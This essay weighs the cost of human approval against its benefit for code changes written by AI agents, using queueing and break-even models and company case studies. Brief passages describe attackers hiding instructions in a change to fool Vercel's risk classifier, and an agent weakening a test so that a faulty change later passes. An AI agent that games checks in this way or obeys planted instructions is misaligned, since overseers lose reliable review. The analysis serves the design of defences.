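If agents raise the number of changes from six a day to nine, the reviewer has 50% more work, but each change takes four times as long to get through review. At 12 a day the reviewer never catches up, and after 20 working days about 40 changes are waiting.

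The formula assumes that changes arrive at random, that most reviews are short and a few are long, and that the reviewer works at the same speed however long the queue gets. The wait will be longer than the formula predicts if changes arrive in batches, as when an agent works overnight and delivers 30 by morning.

Uneven review times also lengthen the wait before a review starts. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a more general formula, in which this wait is proportional to (1 + s)/2, where s is the variance of review times divided by the square of their average. The simple model has s = 1. If every review took equally long, s would be 0 and the wait would halve. In one of the paper's examples, AI-assisted tasks need 15% less human time than manual ones on average, but a few come back for long repairs. The team's queue then gets longer with AI, unless the team was already busy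 more than about 76% of the time without it.

Adding reviewers shortens the wait, but it still grows steeply as the reviewers get busier. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) found this when it simulated a team with two reviewers. If only one person knows the payment code, changes to it wait for that person no matter how many colleagues are free.

Few teams let the backlog grow forever. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the load per reviewer doubled. In the simple model, any reviewer who had already been busy more than half the time could not have kept up. The company managed because reviewers approved more changes without comment, which raises m, and because it let some changes skip human review, which lowers a. A team like this may see short waits and conclude that its approval rule has little downside, even though the rule now also provides little scrutiny.

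### The break-even rule

Let p be the chance that a change is harmful even though it passed the automated checks, and H the loss if it ships. Without human approval, the average loss per change is p × H.

With an approval, the reviewer catches a share d of the harmful changes, and fixing each of those before the merge costs h. The rest still ship. The average loss is then p × d × h + p × (1 − d) × H. The team also pays c for the reviewer's time and w × v for the delay, where w is the delay in days and v is the value of having the change a day sooner. Comparing the two totals, the approval pays if:

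p × d × (H − h) > c + w × v

The left side is the harm an approval prevents on an average change, and the right side is what it costs.

Factories have used a simpler version for decades. The statistician W. Edwards Deming advised companies to inspect incoming parts only if the share of defective ones exceeds the cost of inspecting a part divided by the cost of letting a defective one through. In an example of his retold in *Inspecting Supplier Material* (SPC for Excel, 2005), a television maker tested every circuit, at $0.30 each. Repairing a bad circuit later cost $30, so testing would have saved money if more than 1% were bad. Only 0.015% were, so the company wasted nearly $18 on each 60-circuit television.

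Deming's rule assumes that inspection finds every defect and causes no delay. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a similar rule for checking figures that software has read from documents, but doesn't assume that the check finds every error. It says a practical version may also need to account for queueing delay, among other things.

Under Deming's assumptions, the cheapest policy is to inspect either all the parts or none. The same holds for code changes that nobody can tell apart beforehand, so a team gains from the rule mainly by sorting changes into classes with different risks. Even when the rule favors no inspection, SPC for Excel advises inspecting enough parts to know that the supplier's process is still stable. This matters for coding agents too, because an agent's process can change whenever its developer updates the model.

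### A careful approval and a silent one

Suppose that 1% of changes are harmful after automated checks and that a careful reviewer catches 30% of those. The review takes 24 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, or $40. The change waits a quarter of a day, as in the first row of the queue table, and a day is worth $80, so the delay costs $20. All of these numbers are assumptions. The approval pays if:

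H − h > ($40 + $20) / (1% × 30%) = $20,000

A silent approval is cheaper. Suppose that it takes three minutes, or $5, but catches only 2% of harmful changes, and that the change still waits a quarter of a day:

H − h > ($5 + $20) / (1% × 2%) = $125,000

The silent approval costs 42% as much as the careful one, because the delay costs the same whether or not the reviewer reads anything, but it catches one-fifteenth as many harmful changes. The table shows the average gain or loss per change compared with requiring no approval.

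| Harm avoided by stopping one bad change | Careful approval | Silent approval |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | −$45 | −$24 |
| $20,000 | $0 | −$21 |
| $125,000 | +$315 | $0 |
| $400,000 | +$1,140 | +$55 |

With these numbers, silent approval is never the best of the three choices. The team does better with no approval below $20,000 and with careful approval above it.

Quick approvals may also shorten the queue, but even if they removed the delay completely, the silent approval would break even only at $5 / (1% × 2%) = $25,000 of avoidable harm. The careful approval breaks even at a lower amount, even with its delay.

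*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models how long a person should spend checking an AI's work, and helps explain why a delay makes a quick glance a poor choice. Each extra minute of checking finds fewer faults than the one before. In the paper's example, a fault takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair, but takes up ten hours if it is missed. Checking saves time overall when more than about 0.85% of drafts are faulty, and just above that rate the best check lasts only seconds.

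Lijo's worker can start checking at once, though. If every check also brought a delay worth 12 minutes of work, like the $20 above, the threshold from the same equations would rise to about 4.2%. The shortest check worth making would then last about eight minutes and find 80% of the faults. Code reviewers probably need much longer than that to find 80%, but the same pattern should hold, so a team that has to wait for approval should either get a thorough review or skip the approval.

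A silent approval has other uses, such as leaving a record or giving someone a chance to object, and a team could add their value to the left side of the rule. In the example, these uses would have to be worth up to $25 per change to justify the delay. Authors may also take slightly less care because they expect somebody to check. If that raises the share of harmful changes from 1% to just over 1.02%, the silent approval no longer reduces harm. The careful approval would still reduce harm until the share reached about 1.43%.

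### What moves the threshold

Starting from the careful approval, the table changes some of the assumptions and shows how much avoidable harm would then justify it.

| Assumption changed | Harm needed for approval to pay |
|---|---|
| None | $20,000 |
| 5% of changes are harmful | $4,000 |
| 0.1% of changes are harmful | $200,000 |
| Reviewer catches 60% | $10,000 |
| Nine changes arrive a day, so the wait is one day | $40,000 |
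| Nine changes arrive a day, and the reviewer catches only 15% | $80,000 |
| The change is an urgent fix, worth $5,000 a day | $430,000 |

H depends most directly on whether a team can undo the harm. If wrong dates on a screen cost the invoice shop $500 before someone reverts the change, a careful approval prevents $1.50 of harm on average and costs $60. If the same kind of mistake puts wrong dates in customers' records and repairing them costs $200,000, the approval prevents about $600 of harm on average. Anything that makes a mistake easier to undo, such as a tested backup, reduces the need for approval.

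Rare catastrophes are harder to judge. If a change has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 billion loss, a careful approval prevents $300 of harm on average and is well worth having. If the chance is one in ten million, it prevents $30 and is not. No team could use its own records to tell these two cases apart. Lijo notes that the number of audits needed to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below some level is about three divided by that level, and all of them must be clean. The break-even rate here is one in five million, which would require about 15 million clean audits. The average also understates the problem for a company that the loss would bankrupt. For such changes, it makes more sense to ask what the code could do at worst than to rely on a good track record.

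Agents that run on the same model may also make the same mistake many times. Suppose that 20 agents each submit a change with a 1% chance of being harmful. If their mistakes are independent, there is an 18% chance of at least one harmful change and a very small chance of more than two. If the agents share every mistake, there is a 1% chance that all 20 changes are harmful. The average number of harmful changes is the same in both cases, but 20 failures at once may do far more than 20 times the damage of one, for example if they disable both a service and its backup.

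Shared mistakes can make review more efficient too. If a reviewer has a 30% chance of spotting the fault in each change, reading five of the 20 changes gives an 83% chance of finding it, and the team can then stop all 20. The real chance is lower, because a reviewer who misses the fault once may well miss it again.

Human approval is more valuable when the AI reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose that 5% of an agent's changes are faulty and the AI reviewer catches 80% of the faults. Then p, the share of changes with a fault that the reviewer missed, is 1%. If half the faults come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares, and it catches only 20% of those, p rises to 2.5%. A careful human approval is then worth its delay when the avoidable harm is at least $8,000, instead of $20,000, provided that the person doesn't pick up the same misunderstanding from the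 agent's description.

A growing volume of changes lengthens the wait for approval and can also lead reviewers to miss more errors. Bartolucci and Vivo argue that skipping more checks can be rational, because every minute spent on one draft delays all the others. In their model, reviewers leave a draft unchecked if its chance of being wrong is below a threshold, which rises as delaying the queue does more harm. When they made risky drafts more common in one calculation, the threshold rose from 11% to 33%, so reviewers skipped more drafts even though more drafts were bad.

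For the same reason, an approval costs more than the change's own wait suggests. Suppose that nine changes arrive a day and three of them are low-risk. With all nine in the queue, they wait nine days in total. Without the three, the other six wait a quarter of a day each, or 1.5 days in total. Removing three approvals saves 7.5 days of waiting, or 2.5 days per approval. At $80 a day, that delay costs $200. Adding the reviewer's $40 brings the cost of each approval to $240, which raises the harm needed to justify requiring approval for these changes to $80,000.

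If reviewers have time for only a fixed number of changes, they should take the ones where review is expected to save the most. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves this for AI systems that pass some cases to a person, and shows that each additional review then saves less than the last. But the proof assumes accurate estimates of how likely the AI is to be wrong in each case, and few software teams have those.

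### Which inputs anyone has measured

A team can measure the delay and the reviewer's time fairly well from its own records. c should also include the author's time. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites Google's finding that the average change takes about 60 minutes of active work from when it is sent for review until it is submitted. If the author of the example change spent an extra hour on it at $100, the break-even harm would rise from $20,000 to about $53,000. Agents can now do much of this work, so the human cost may be falling.

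The value of committing a change a day sooner is mostly a guess. It is high for a security fix and close to zero for tidying up old code. A steady delay doesn't reduce how much a team finishes in a month, so many teams may be overestimating the value of that day.

For p there are only stand-ins:

| Stand-in for p | Rate | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests reverted within 90 days, by agent | 6.1% to 14.5% | Many reverts concern harmless changes |
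| The same for people's pull requests | 11.5% | As above |
| AI patches that passed a benchmark's tests but failed stronger ones | 18.6% | A wrong patch often does little damage |
| Industry benchmark for failed changes | 4% | Usually counts deployments, which can contain many changes |

The revert rates come from *Not All Agents Are Equal*, which looked for commits with revert-style messages that touched the pull request's most-changed file. Some of those commits may have undone a different change to that file, and the search missed rewrites without such messages. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) gives the benchmark figure, 2,682 of 14,446 patches. The 4% comes from DX, a company that measures engineering teams' performance, and many organisations in its data moved up or down by three percentage points.

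All of these rates are above the 1% in the example, but they don't show that approval is worth its delay more often than the example suggests, because p and the average damage per fault have to use the same definition of harm. A team that counts every small fault as harmful gets a higher p but a lower average damage.

Getting p wrong can also affect how carefully a reviewer checks. Lijo had an AI reviewer check the figures in short business briefs written by another AI. When Lijo told it that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. People may react differently, but a team that trusts its agents too much could require too few approvals and also review too carelessly when it does require them.

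Detection rates come from experiments with planted flaws and from known bugs in open-source projects, so the 30% and 2% figures are guesses when applied to everyday reviews of agents' changes.

The cost of a harmful change is the least certain input. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Michel Baudin's blog, 2017) calls Deming's formula "logically unimpeachable" but points out that most of a defect's cost is damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to quantify.

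The extra $344,000 a year in downtime costs that InfoQ (2026) reports is calculated from illustrative inputs. It comes from a sample calculator in *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery. According to Kodus' *DORA 2026*, the calculator assumes that an hour of downtime costs $100,000 and that recovery takes four hours, so each failure costs $400,000. It also assumes that AI raises the number of deployments from 50 to 56 a year and the share that fail from 5% to 6%.

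An approval's value depends on whether the 5% failure rate applies to each change or to each deployment. If p were 5% for each change, a careful approval would prevent about $6,000 of harm and would be well worth its $60 cost. But if 5% of deployments failed, each deployment contained 100 changes, and a single bad change caused each failure, p would be 0.05% for each change. The approval would then prevent about $60 of harm, the same as its cost.

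### Whether the balance has already tipped

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that mandatory human review is no longer worth the time for routine changes. Reviewing takes 10% to 15% of developers' working hours at large organisations, and that time stays the same while AI reviewers leave fewer defects for people to find. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and code that the law requires a named person to answer for. He also concedes that an AI reviewer may miss the same faults as the AI that wrote the code, and suggests using several models.

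The evidence supports the direction of this argument. In the calculation from Yang and colleagues' data, the number of bugs a person found that an AI reviewer had missed halved in five months. That halves p × d and doubles the harm needed to justify an approval, from $20,000 to $40,000 in the example.

But Monperrus doesn't estimate p, d or H, so the paper can't show that human approval has stopped being worthwhile for any particular kind of change. For a typo in a help page, it probably stopped being worthwhile long before AI reviewers existed. For a change that could do $1 million of damage, careful approval would still be worthwhile after p × d had halved four more times.

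## Letting agents merge low-risk changes

If human approval is worth the delay only for some changes, a team has to identify those changes before anyone reads the code. Several software companies now do this by sorting changes into risk tiers. Low-risk changes merge after passing automated checks and, usually, an AI review, while people approve the rest.

### How a tiered system handles a change

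Suppose the agent at the invoice shop proposes its fix for the British dates. The team first needs to know how much harm the change could do. The simplest method is to keep a list of file paths where changes need a person's review, such as the payment folder. But one file can contain both a help text and an exchange rate, so some teams also have a language model read each change to judge its risk.

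Vercel, which hosts websites, lets low-risk changes to the code behind its own site, sign-up pages and dashboards merge without human review. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes how a model reads the changed lines, title and description, then labels the change high-risk or low-risk. High-risk changes affect logins, payments, security, infrastructure or data integrity. Low-risk ones include styling, documentation, tests and features that are still switched off. The model must quote lines from the change before labeling it, so that it judges the code and not just the title. Whatever the label, a person must approve any change that touches 100 or more files or a path with a designated owner.

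The date fix would be low-risk if it only affected what appears on a screen, but it should be classed as high-risk if the same function also wrote dates into customers' records.

The change also has to pass automated checks and AI review. Anthropic's Claude Code team starts both before there is a pull request, as Wang explains in *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026). The agent runs the tests and the build, and a second agent reads the change in a fresh context, without the first agent's working notes. Once the pull request is open, more checks run on several platforms. Several AI reviewers look for bugs at the same time, other agents vote on whether each reported bug is real, and a separate review covers security. A failed check or an unresolved finding blocks the merge.

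A classifier then decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. A person must always approve changes to some code, including billing, the program that updates Claude Code on users' machines and the files that configure the automated checks, according to paddo's *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), a programmer's response to Wang's post.

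Approved changes join a merge queue, which reruns the checks on the newest version of the shared code, because two changes can each pass on their own and still break something together.

The new code then goes out in stages. It starts behind a feature flag, a switch that turns it on or off without another release. Anthropic's employees use it first, then customers on the channel that gets the newest versions, then those on the stable channel. The author and the engineer on call watch for faults and can switch the flag off, merge a fix or revert the change.

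Staged release reduces the harm from a bad change, and so the need for approval. If 1% of the shop's customers get the new dates first and the team notices their complaints, the other 99% never see the mistake. But this works only if the first users include people the fault affects. A British office trying out the date fix would see nothing wrong with it. Rare faults can also be missed, since one that affects 1 in 10,000 customers has about a 90% chance of affecting none of the first 1,000.

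Finally, Anthropic logs each automatic approval with the reasons for it, and staff audit a sample that includes more of the riskier changes, according to Clinton.

### Anthropic's experience

Anthropic took more than six months to reach this point. Wu told Willison that people reviewed everything at first. When the AI reviewer seemed to be catching every issue in changes to certain files, the team stopped requiring human review for those files. People may have missed some issues too, so when a change later causes an incident, the team adds it to a set of test cases. It tests each new model on this set before using the model as a reviewer.

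New AI reviewers start in what Clinton calls shadow mode, where they post comments for people to approve. Staff also test the reviewers by trying to get malicious changes past them. This is a better test than counting how often people agree with the reviewers, because the staff know which changes are bad.

The number of changes has since grown. Anthropic (2026) reports that its main codebase, which is separate from Claude Code's, averaged about 2,500 merges a day in May 2026 and passed 30,000 a day in September. The September figure seems to be a peak. Willison's *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (2026) describes the company's chart as showing about 17,000 merges a day early in the month and 30,401 on the busiest day. Anthropic also replaced its pull requests with a new review system over the summer, so the average change may not be the same size as before.

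Even so, people could not have read all of it carefully. The break-even example assumed 24 minutes for a careful review. At that rate, 30,000 changes would occupy 1,500 people for a full working day.

The best evidence on quality comes from the Claude Code team. According to Wang, the team's merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September, and the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more pull requests in total.

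This doesn't show that automatic approval was safe, because Anthropic released several stronger models over the same months, and better drafts would have reduced the revert rate under any approval rule. The team treats reverts and incidents as a limit on how much human review it can cut. It wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without more reverts or incidents.

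Clinton estimates that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. That is a good reason to add AI review, but the estimate has a similar weakness because it doesn't show what happens when a team also removes the human reviewer.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells the tools. In November 2026 it launched Claude Ship in beta, as Pogorelec reports in *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026). The product includes an AI reviewer, an agent that repairs failing pull requests, and a program that can approve routine changes. Customers write a policy that sets how many people must approve changes to each path and where Claude may approve. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* explains that the strictest matching rule applies and that the program reads the policy from the repository's default branch,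 so an agent can't loosen the rules for its own change by editing the policy in the same pull request.

Anthropic's *Claude Ship* advises customers to start in observe mode, in which Claude posts its decisions but approves nothing, and to enforce those decisions once they match the reviewers'. Matching is a weak test if the reviewers approve nearly everything. If they approve 95% of changes, a program that approved every change without reading it would agree with them 95% of the time. Customers would learn more by checking Claude's decisions only on changes that reviewers rejected or that later caused trouble.

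In its course for customers, Anthropic tells them to use branch protection that requires a code owner's approval, which is more cautious than its own practice.

### Intercom's figures

Intercom, a customer-service software company, approves a little over 19% of pull requests in its two main codebases without a human reviewer. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes a review agent that divides the work among several smaller agents. One checks whether the change does what its description claims, another looks for logical errors, and others check safety and compliance with the company's coding rules. The system does not approve large changes, and any engineer can ask for a human review.

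Over nine months, Intercom's deployments doubled while downtime from breaking code changes fell by 35%. The company presents this as evidence that AI approval can make software safer, but much else changed in those months. Intercom was trying to double the productivity of its whole research and development staff, and it made Claude Code its only AI coding tool, which was producing over 95% of daily code by the time of an interview on the podcast On Rails. Lenny's Newsletter (2026) also describes dashboards that show engineers how their AI use compares with their colleagues', and attributes the faster pace partly to foundations Intercom had built earlier.

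By a rough calculation, automatic approval could directly explain only a small part of the improvement. Suppose Intercom used to have 100 hours of downtime from 1,000 deployments. At that rate, 2,000 deployments would have caused 200 hours, but the company had only 65, so it avoided 135 hours. If the automatically approved 19% had caused no downtime at all, that would account for 38 of those 135 hours. The real share is probably smaller, because the system approves changes that were less risky to begin with.

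Automatic approval could also have helped indirectly, by encouraging smaller changes or giving reviewers more time for the changes they still reviewed. Intercom's AI evaluates about 60% of all pull requests, so it may have caught faults in changes that people then approved. That benefit would come from AI review, which a company could use while still requiring human approval.

Intercom's pilot provides more direct but limited evidence. The company put just over 100 pull requests through the approval system and reverted none. Even if the true revert rate had been 2%, there would have been about a 13% chance of seeing no reverts.

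The company also found that it reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes, compared with 5.39% of human-written ones. This difference is hard to interpret when agents drive 93% of pull requests, because the few changes that people still write by hand may be unusually difficult. The comparison also doesn't separate changes approved by agents from those approved by people.

However, more merging doesn't reduce incidents by itself. At Honeycomb, which sells tools for monitoring software, merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to 74 as AI took over most of the coding, and incidents grew roughly in line with the number of changes, according to the company's *30 to 70 PRs a Day*.

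### Vercel's comparison

Vercel came closer to isolating the effect of approval. It used to require a person to approve every change in a codebase with about 400 pull requests a week. More than half of the approvals had no comments, and 18% took less than five minutes.

The company introduced automatic approval in three phases. The classifier first labelled changes without affecting anything, and engineers spent about three weeks improving its instructions. Then it posted an explanation of its label on each pull request, with a link for reporting mistakes. In the last phase, low-risk changes could merge without a human reviewer, as 58% of all pull requests in the codebase now do.

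| | Approved automatically | Low-risk, but a person reviewed it |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 671 | 513 |
| Reverted | 0 | 2 |
| Median time to merge | 0.5 hours | 2.3 hours |

Both groups had the same risk label, so this is a much better comparison than Intercom's. However, reviews of low-risk changes were voluntary rather than randomly assigned, and engineers may have asked for one when they were unsure about their code. There were also only two reverts. If review made no difference, there would still be a 19% chance of both being in the reviewed group.

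The results suggest that reverts are rare among the changes Vercel labels low-risk. None of the 671 changes was reverted, and the company puts the upper limit on the revert rate at 0.6%. The results can't show whether review would have prevented faults that nobody reverted, such as a confusing page or a duplicated function.

Skipping review saved the most time among the slowest changes. The median automatically approved change merged within half an hour, less than two hours faster than the median reviewed change. At the 90th percentile, skipping review saved about 58 hours. Across the whole codebase, the average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9.

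Customer.io, which makes marketing software, reports similar savings for easy changes. According to *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, AI-approved pull requests took 33 minutes, compared with 3.5 hours before the system existed, while high-risk ones took about a day. The 3.5-hour figure covers both easy and hard changes, so some of the apparent saving comes from picking the easy ones.

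At Vercel, removing low-risk changes from the review queue may also have improved the remaining reviews. Each reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and large high-risk changes got a first review after 9 hours instead of 24.7. The share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Some of that increase probably came from the warning that the classifier posts on high-risk changes. In the experiments with planted flaws, reviewers found far more security problems when told to look for them.

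Only one rollback during the experiment was linked to an incident. The classifier had labelled that change high-risk, and a person approved it anyway.

### The precedent of dependency updates

Teams were letting software propose and merge changes long before coding agents existed. Most programs rely on outside packages, and keeping these up to date is dull work. Bots such as Dependabot and Renovate check for new versions and open a pull request for each one. A team can let the bot merge small updates, such as from version 2.4.1 to 2.4.2, if all the tests pass.

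Such a bot swamped a team at Elastic, a search software company, with updates to review. Elastic says that in about six months, Renovate's pull requests updated 41% of the project's dependencies, and the bot became one of the project's most prolific contributors. Elastic wanted to stay up to date, so instead of slowing the bot down, it set up a process for fixing, approving and merging the updates. The 41% figure shows that bots can do a lot of routine work, but not how many of the updates caused problems.

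Update bots are a good precedent for automatic merging because each change has the same narrow purpose and the team can usually go back to the previous version. Stark writes that at the software company Ona, human reviewers often contributed only "LGTM" to updates like these, wording changes, and small bug fixes in well-tested files. But a coding agent can write almost anything, so a team's trust in an update bot is little reason to give an agent the same permissions.

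Even an ordinary-looking update can be dangerous. If an attacker takes over a package and publishes a malicious version, the bot will propose it like any other, and the tests may well pass. A reviewer who reads only the version number adds very little protection. Clinton lists poisoned dependencies among the main threats Anthropic designs its checks against. Waiting a few days before merging new versions gives other people time to discover an attack, but it also delays security fixes.

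### Risky changes with a low-risk label

A tiered system depends on accurate labels, because a mislabelled change may reach customers without anyone reading it. Vercel's classifier flags 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes as high-risk. If 20 of Vercel's 400 weekly pull requests concerned security, one or two would get a low-risk label each week. Some of them might be harmless, and the rule about designated owners would catch others.

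Vercel tuned the model to err toward false alarms, each of which leads to one unnecessary review. But its instructions also tell the model to classify a change as low-risk when the changed lines show no evidence of risk. That default is reasonable for styling but poor for faults that depend on code elsewhere. The date fix might change one word in a formatting function, with nothing nearby to show that another program copies the result into customers' records.

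An attacker can also try to mislead the classifier by hiding instructions in the change. Vercel removes invisible characters that could carry such instructions, never automatically approves changes from first-time contributors, and gives the classifier no tools, so it can only return a label. The company says that a successful attack would, at worst, get one low-risk change approved automatically. This seems too optimistic, because an attacker would try to get a high-risk change labelled low-risk, and a trick that worked once might work again.

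Automatic checks have a related weakness. Vercel's low-risk category includes changes to tests. If an agent weakened a test in one pull request, that change could merge automatically, and a faulty change to the main code could then pass the weakened test. Neither change would look alarming by itself. A team could reduce this risk by requiring a person to approve any change that deletes a test or makes it easier to pass.

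Vercel had planned to stop the experiment if its overall revert rate tripled from 1.7% to 5.1%. That threshold would have been too insensitive on its own. Because 58% of changes skipped review, engineers would have had to revert about 7.6% of those changes to reach it, assuming the rest were still reverted at the old rate. Vercel also checked the revert rate of unreviewed changes separately against a 1% limit, which is a much more useful test.

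### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Clinton argues that several AI reviewers with narrow jobs are safer than one general reviewer because they don't share biases and blind spots. Separate instructions can keep each reviewer focused on one task. But if the reviewers all run on the same model, they may still misunderstand the same things.

paddo tested models on real changes from a production codebase and found that they often repeated their mistakes. One version of Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. A vote among five copies of the first model would have endorsed the same wrong answer.

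Paddo also had models from other companies review changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of 51 reviews, the second model found a serious bug that Claude accepted as real when it checked the finding. One bug made the program count a refund twice after a payment timed out, and another let a user read other people's files.

These numbers overstate how much a different model adds. Twelve of the 29 reviews came from one large pull request, and the author introduced some of the bugs in commits made between the two reviews. The second models were also not compared with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong. Still, adding a model from another company costs little, and catching the refund bug alone would probably have covered the cost.

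### How many approvals to audit

Audits can reveal faults that the classifier and the AI reviewers both missed, if the sample is large enough. Suppose that 1% of automatically approved changes contain a fault, and auditors pick 300 at random. The chance that none of the 300 contains a fault is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean sample of that size is therefore fairly good evidence that the fault rate is below 1%.

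This assumes the auditors recognise every fault they see. If they recognise only 30%, as the careful reviewer did in the break-even example, each change has a 0.3% chance of producing a finding, and the chance of a clean audit rises to 41%.

| Changes audited | Chance of finding nothing if auditors recognise every fault | Chance of finding nothing if they recognise 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 74% |
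| 300 | 5% | 41% |
| 1,000 | Under 0.01% | 5% |

At 24 minutes each, auditing 300 changes takes 120 hours, and auditing 1,000 takes 400. Those are a lot of hours for a small team, but a company that automatically merged 30,000 changes a day would reach 300 by sampling 1% of one day's changes.

Sampling riskier changes more often, as Anthropic does, lets auditors find more faults with the same effort. Suppose half of all faults are in the riskiest tenth of changes, where the fault rate is 5%, compared with about 0.56% elsewhere. If auditors who recognise every fault take 150 changes from each group, the chance of finding nothing falls from 5% to about 0.02%. To estimate the overall fault rate, the team then has to calculate a rate for each group and weight it by the group's share of all changes, because risky changes make up half the sample but only a tenth of the total.

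Clean audits also become outdated when the team switches to a new model for writing or reviewing code, because the old results no longer show how often faults get through.

### Keeping people who understand the code

Reviewers also get to know the code by reading changes, and automatic merging doesn't replace that. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase any more. That was probably true of large projects before agents, but each part usually had someone who had read most of its changes.

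The team now relies partly on Claude for this knowledge. Fung (2026) reports in *Running an AI-native engineering org* that engineers who used to look for the person who wrote some code now ask Claude first. This works well for many questions and interrupts colleagues less, but it is riskier when Claude has misunderstood the code, because fewer people can tell. Fung still wants specialists to review security-sensitive code and the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts of the system.

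People may also struggle to follow what agents do to each other's work. InfoQ describes one pull request at Anthropic that went through more than fifty rounds of AI review overnight. According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. In a similar loop that paddo had seen, earlier fixes may have caused some of the later bugs.

Optional reviews preserve some shared knowledge. At Vercel, people still reviewed 43% of low-risk changes when they no longer had to, though 70% of those reviews had no comments. A team could also ask someone to read a weekly summary of changes to the part of the program they maintain. Neither Vercel nor Anthropic has measured whether its engineers now take longer to diagnose faults that the AI can't.

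### The case for approving every change

Mabl, a company that sells software-testing tools, has agents working across its codebases. The company says AI can block bad code, but a person always approves the merge. An AI reviewer's mistaken block wastes some time, which is less harmful than a mistaken approval that puts a fault into the shared code.

SLSA's highest level and PCI SSC's guidance also call for human approval, with some exceptions. Intercom and Vercel say their systems comply with SOC 2. Intercom consulted its auditors before expanding automatic approval, which seems wise for any company that has promised its customers human review.

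Defenders of universal approval can point to cases where a colleague had information that the AI reviewer lacked. At Honeycomb, an automated reviewer reported a serious bug in a cache, but an engineer replied that the bug could not occur because the cache only held directory names. The same engineer had asked for much more thorough testing of the AI-driven change, and the team eventually shipped a simpler version. An agent acting on the automated review might have added protection against a bug that didn't exist.

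With a universal rule, a team also doesn't have to predict which changes are harmless. The rule is easier to explain and harder to loosen gradually. Intercom mentions a goal of having AI approve more than half of its pull requests, and Wu says Anthropic is trying to reach a point where people don't need to be involved. Each step may be sensible, but a team that starts by letting agents merge changes to help pages can end up giving them permissions it would never have agreed to at the start.

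Requiring review doesn't ensure that people read the changes. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites data from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering work, showing that merges with no review rose by 31.3% as teams adopted AI more heavily. Osmani, who later co-wrote the Claude Code team's account with Wang, notes that nobody had decided to stop reviewing. Faros also reports a large rise in incidents per pull request, though its data can't show how much of that rise came from the missing reviews.

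The case for requiring approval of every change is therefore strongest for a team whose reviewers can still keep up. Such a team may lose little by keeping the rule, especially if most of its changes affect payments or customers' records. If its reviewers can't keep up, they will approve many changes practically unread anyway, and the team won't have chosen which ones.
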